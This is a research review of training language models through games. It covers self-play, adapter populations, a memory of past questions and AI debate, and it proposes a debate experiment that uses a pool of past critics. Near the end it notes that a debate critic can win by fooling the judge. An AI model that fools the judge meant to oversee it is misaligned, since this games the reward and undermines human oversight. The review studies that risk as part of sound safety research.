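Studies of other games between language models suggest that training against a single fixed opponent works poorly and that a memory of earlier training can help. This evidence is indirect, and most of the games are not zero-sum.

In *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned simple games by playing against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model against fixed expert opponents. The table shows the average scores of the two models that trained on tic-tac-toe, with separate figures for moving first and second in competitive games.

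| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained against a fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (used in training) | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Leduc poker | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Simple Hanabi (cooperative) | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The model trained against a fixed opponent became better at tic-tac-toe but did worse in most of the games it had not trained on. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its opponent. The test opponents were strong search programs or equilibrium strategies, so the model's advantage at tic-tac-toe may partly come from practice against similar play.

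A second model, trained against a fixed expert at a small poker game, scored exactly zero in every other game. This looks more like an inability to make legal moves than a narrow strategy, so the tic-tac-toe results are better evidence about how opponents affect training. They show the danger of training against only one opponent, which fits the frozen-critic results, but the study did not include a pool of past versions.

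*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trains populations of four "teachers", which write programming problems, and four "students", which solve them. A program checks the answers. Each member is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared, frozen 7-billion-parameter model.

The teacher's reward is the fraction of the student's attempts that fail, or 0 if they all fail. For example, if the student solves a problem in 75% of its attempts, the teacher gets 0.25. The student's score is negative if it never solves the problem, so both sides prefer a problem the student sometimes solves to an impossible one. The game is therefore not zero-sum.

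The method uses a form of AlphaStar's prioritised sampling to pair teachers with students, favouring even matches. It draws only on current members. Every ten steps, it replaces the weakest quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the strongest.

The students' success rate rose and fell throughout training, and the lead passed back and forth between students and teachers. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race. The pattern alone would fit cycling just as well, but the teachers' programs also became steadily longer and more complex and covered more kinds of problem. The population's test scores are better evidence of progress than the oscillation. On recent competitive-programming problems, its members averaged 27.0%, against 17.3% for a single model that wrote and solved its own problems.

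The population's contribution is less clear. Each adapter received as much computation as the single model, so the whole population used about eight times as much. One teacher and one student, without a population, beat the single model on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles was the main cause of the improvement.

The most useful result for a debate with past opponents may be that training eight adapters took only 1.31 times as long as training one on the same hardware, because they all shared the large frozen model. Saved opponents could share it too. At 50 megabytes each, 100 opponents' adapters would fit in 5 gigabytes, while 100 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 1,400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Kenton and colleagues trained all their model's weights, so a developer would first have to check that debate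 training works equally well with adapters.

### A memory of old questions

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found something close to cycling in R-Zero, a method in which one model writes maths questions and another learns to answer them. If the solver's most common answer to a question appears in a share s of its attempts, the question writer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, so it peaks at s = 0.5. This game isn't zero-sum either.

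R-Zero penalises its question writer for questions that resemble others in the same batch, but it keeps no memory of earlier batches. As training went on, the share of new questions that duplicated old ones rose from 71% to 84%, as judged by a language model. Li and colleagues describe this as cycling between iterations, although a question writer that kept producing the same kinds of questions throughout would also produce many duplicates.

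Their remedy stores every suitable question and penalises new ones that are too similar to the record. The penalty for a new question is

½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

where either bracket counts as zero if it is negative. If the closest stored question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average over the record is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, or half the largest possible reward. To look past superficial wording, the method turns each question into a short program that solves it and compares the programs.

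The record is also used to train the solver, with old questions making up 30% of its training examples. Li and colleagues tested the two uses of the record separately on a 4-billion-parameter model, measuring its average score on seven maths tests after five rounds.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.6 |
| Without replaying old questions | 51.2 |
| Without penalising similarity to old questions | 49.9 |
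| Without either | 49.6 |

Avoiding old questions and practising them both seem to help, but avoiding them mattered more. R-Zero reached 49.1 after three rounds but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Even with the memory, 53% of new questions in the last round were duplicates by the language model's count.

Li and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that would be useful for debaters. They tested solvers from every round on 200 questions from each round. The table shows the share of questions each solver answered correctly.

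| Questions from | Original model | Solver 1 | Solver 3 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

The last solver did best on questions from all three rounds, so there is no sign that it forgot how to answer old ones. The comparison doesn't include a solver trained without replay, so it can't show whether replay prevented forgetting.

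R-Diverse is the only one of these studies that tests a record of past training material. Its penalty uses the record to push a player away from its own past behaviour, whereas fictitious play trains a player to answer its opponent's past behaviour. A debate developer could similarly penalise a critic for repeating old arguments, but a correct objection may be worth repeating.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested opponent selection more directly. In its method, two models from a pool answer the same instruction while the others judge the answers. Each model has a reputation based on its past results. Early in training, the method tends to pair models with very different reputations, which gives clear winners to learn from. It gradually shifts to closer matches, from which the models learn finer distinctions.

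In the paper's ablations, matching by reputation improved the results. But all the opponents were current members of the pool, and in one version of the method every model trained on the winning answers, including the model that had lost. The result supports choosing opponents carefully in a group of models that learn from one another, but it is little evidence about zero-sum contests.

### The missing experiment

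In theory, answering an opponent's whole history can work even when the number of possible arguments is astronomical. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, analyse a version of fictitious play with random noise in the scores, like the one that Dziwoki and Horčík proved fast in every zero-sum game. With N possible responses, a player's average shortfall after T rounds, compared with the best fixed response in hindsight, is at most on the order of

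√(ln N / T)

If a response consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, N is 2^1000 and ln N is about 693. Ignoring the constant, it takes about 69,000 rounds to reach an average shortfall of 0.1. That is few compared with the number of possible responses, but each round requires an exact best response to the noisy scores, and training a language model doesn't provide one.

Chen and colleagues also ran debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions, but they tested only the noise, without training or past opponents. They added random errors to the judge's feedback and made the debaters' wording more random. The judge chose the right answer more often with both changes than with neither (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test), but this is weak evidence because they tried three variants.

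The table shows how the training studies chose their opponents.

| Study | Zero-sum? | Opponents in training | Use of past versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | yes, apart from penalties | current version | tests against versions from nearby checkpoints |
| Arnesen and colleagues | yes | current version | tournament to measure progress |
| Yuan and colleagues | two of three training games | current version or fixed expert | none |
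| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | no | current population | none |
| Li and colleagues | no | current version | stored questions to avoid and replay |
| Hahn and colleagues | no | current pool | none |

None of these studies trained the same debaters with and without an opponent pool using equal computation. Kenton and colleagues' setup would suit this experiment well. Both runs would start from the same model and use the same judge, word limits and total amount of generated text. In one run, the solver would always face the current critic. In the other, a saved critic would reply in perhaps a fifth of the solver's training examples, and the current critic would train on some stored solutions. The saved critics should come from all stages of training, not only the most recent.

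The fourfold cut in the learning rate should be tested separately. Kenton and colleagues made it to keep training stable. Past opponents change more slowly than current ones, so training against a pool of them might stay stable at a higher learning rate, which might save more computation than the pool uses. Each version would need its own tuning, because poor tuning may have made self-play look weaker than it was in earlier comparisons.

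Every solver should then debate every critic, including those from the other run. A late solver that loses to early critics has either cycled or forgotten. If neither run produces such losses, a pool of past opponents has little to prevent. The researchers would also need to train new critics against the frozen solvers, because the attacks on Go programs showed that a program can do well against old opponents and still have a serious weakness.

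The experiment would have to measure the solver's accuracy against known answers and how well the judge's verdicts match those answers, as well as win rates, because a critic can win by fooling the judge. Each version would need several runs, since the gap between debate and the judge alone was only two points. A pool of past opponents might be worth having even if it left peak accuracy unchanged, as long as it kept accuracy from falling later in a longer run.
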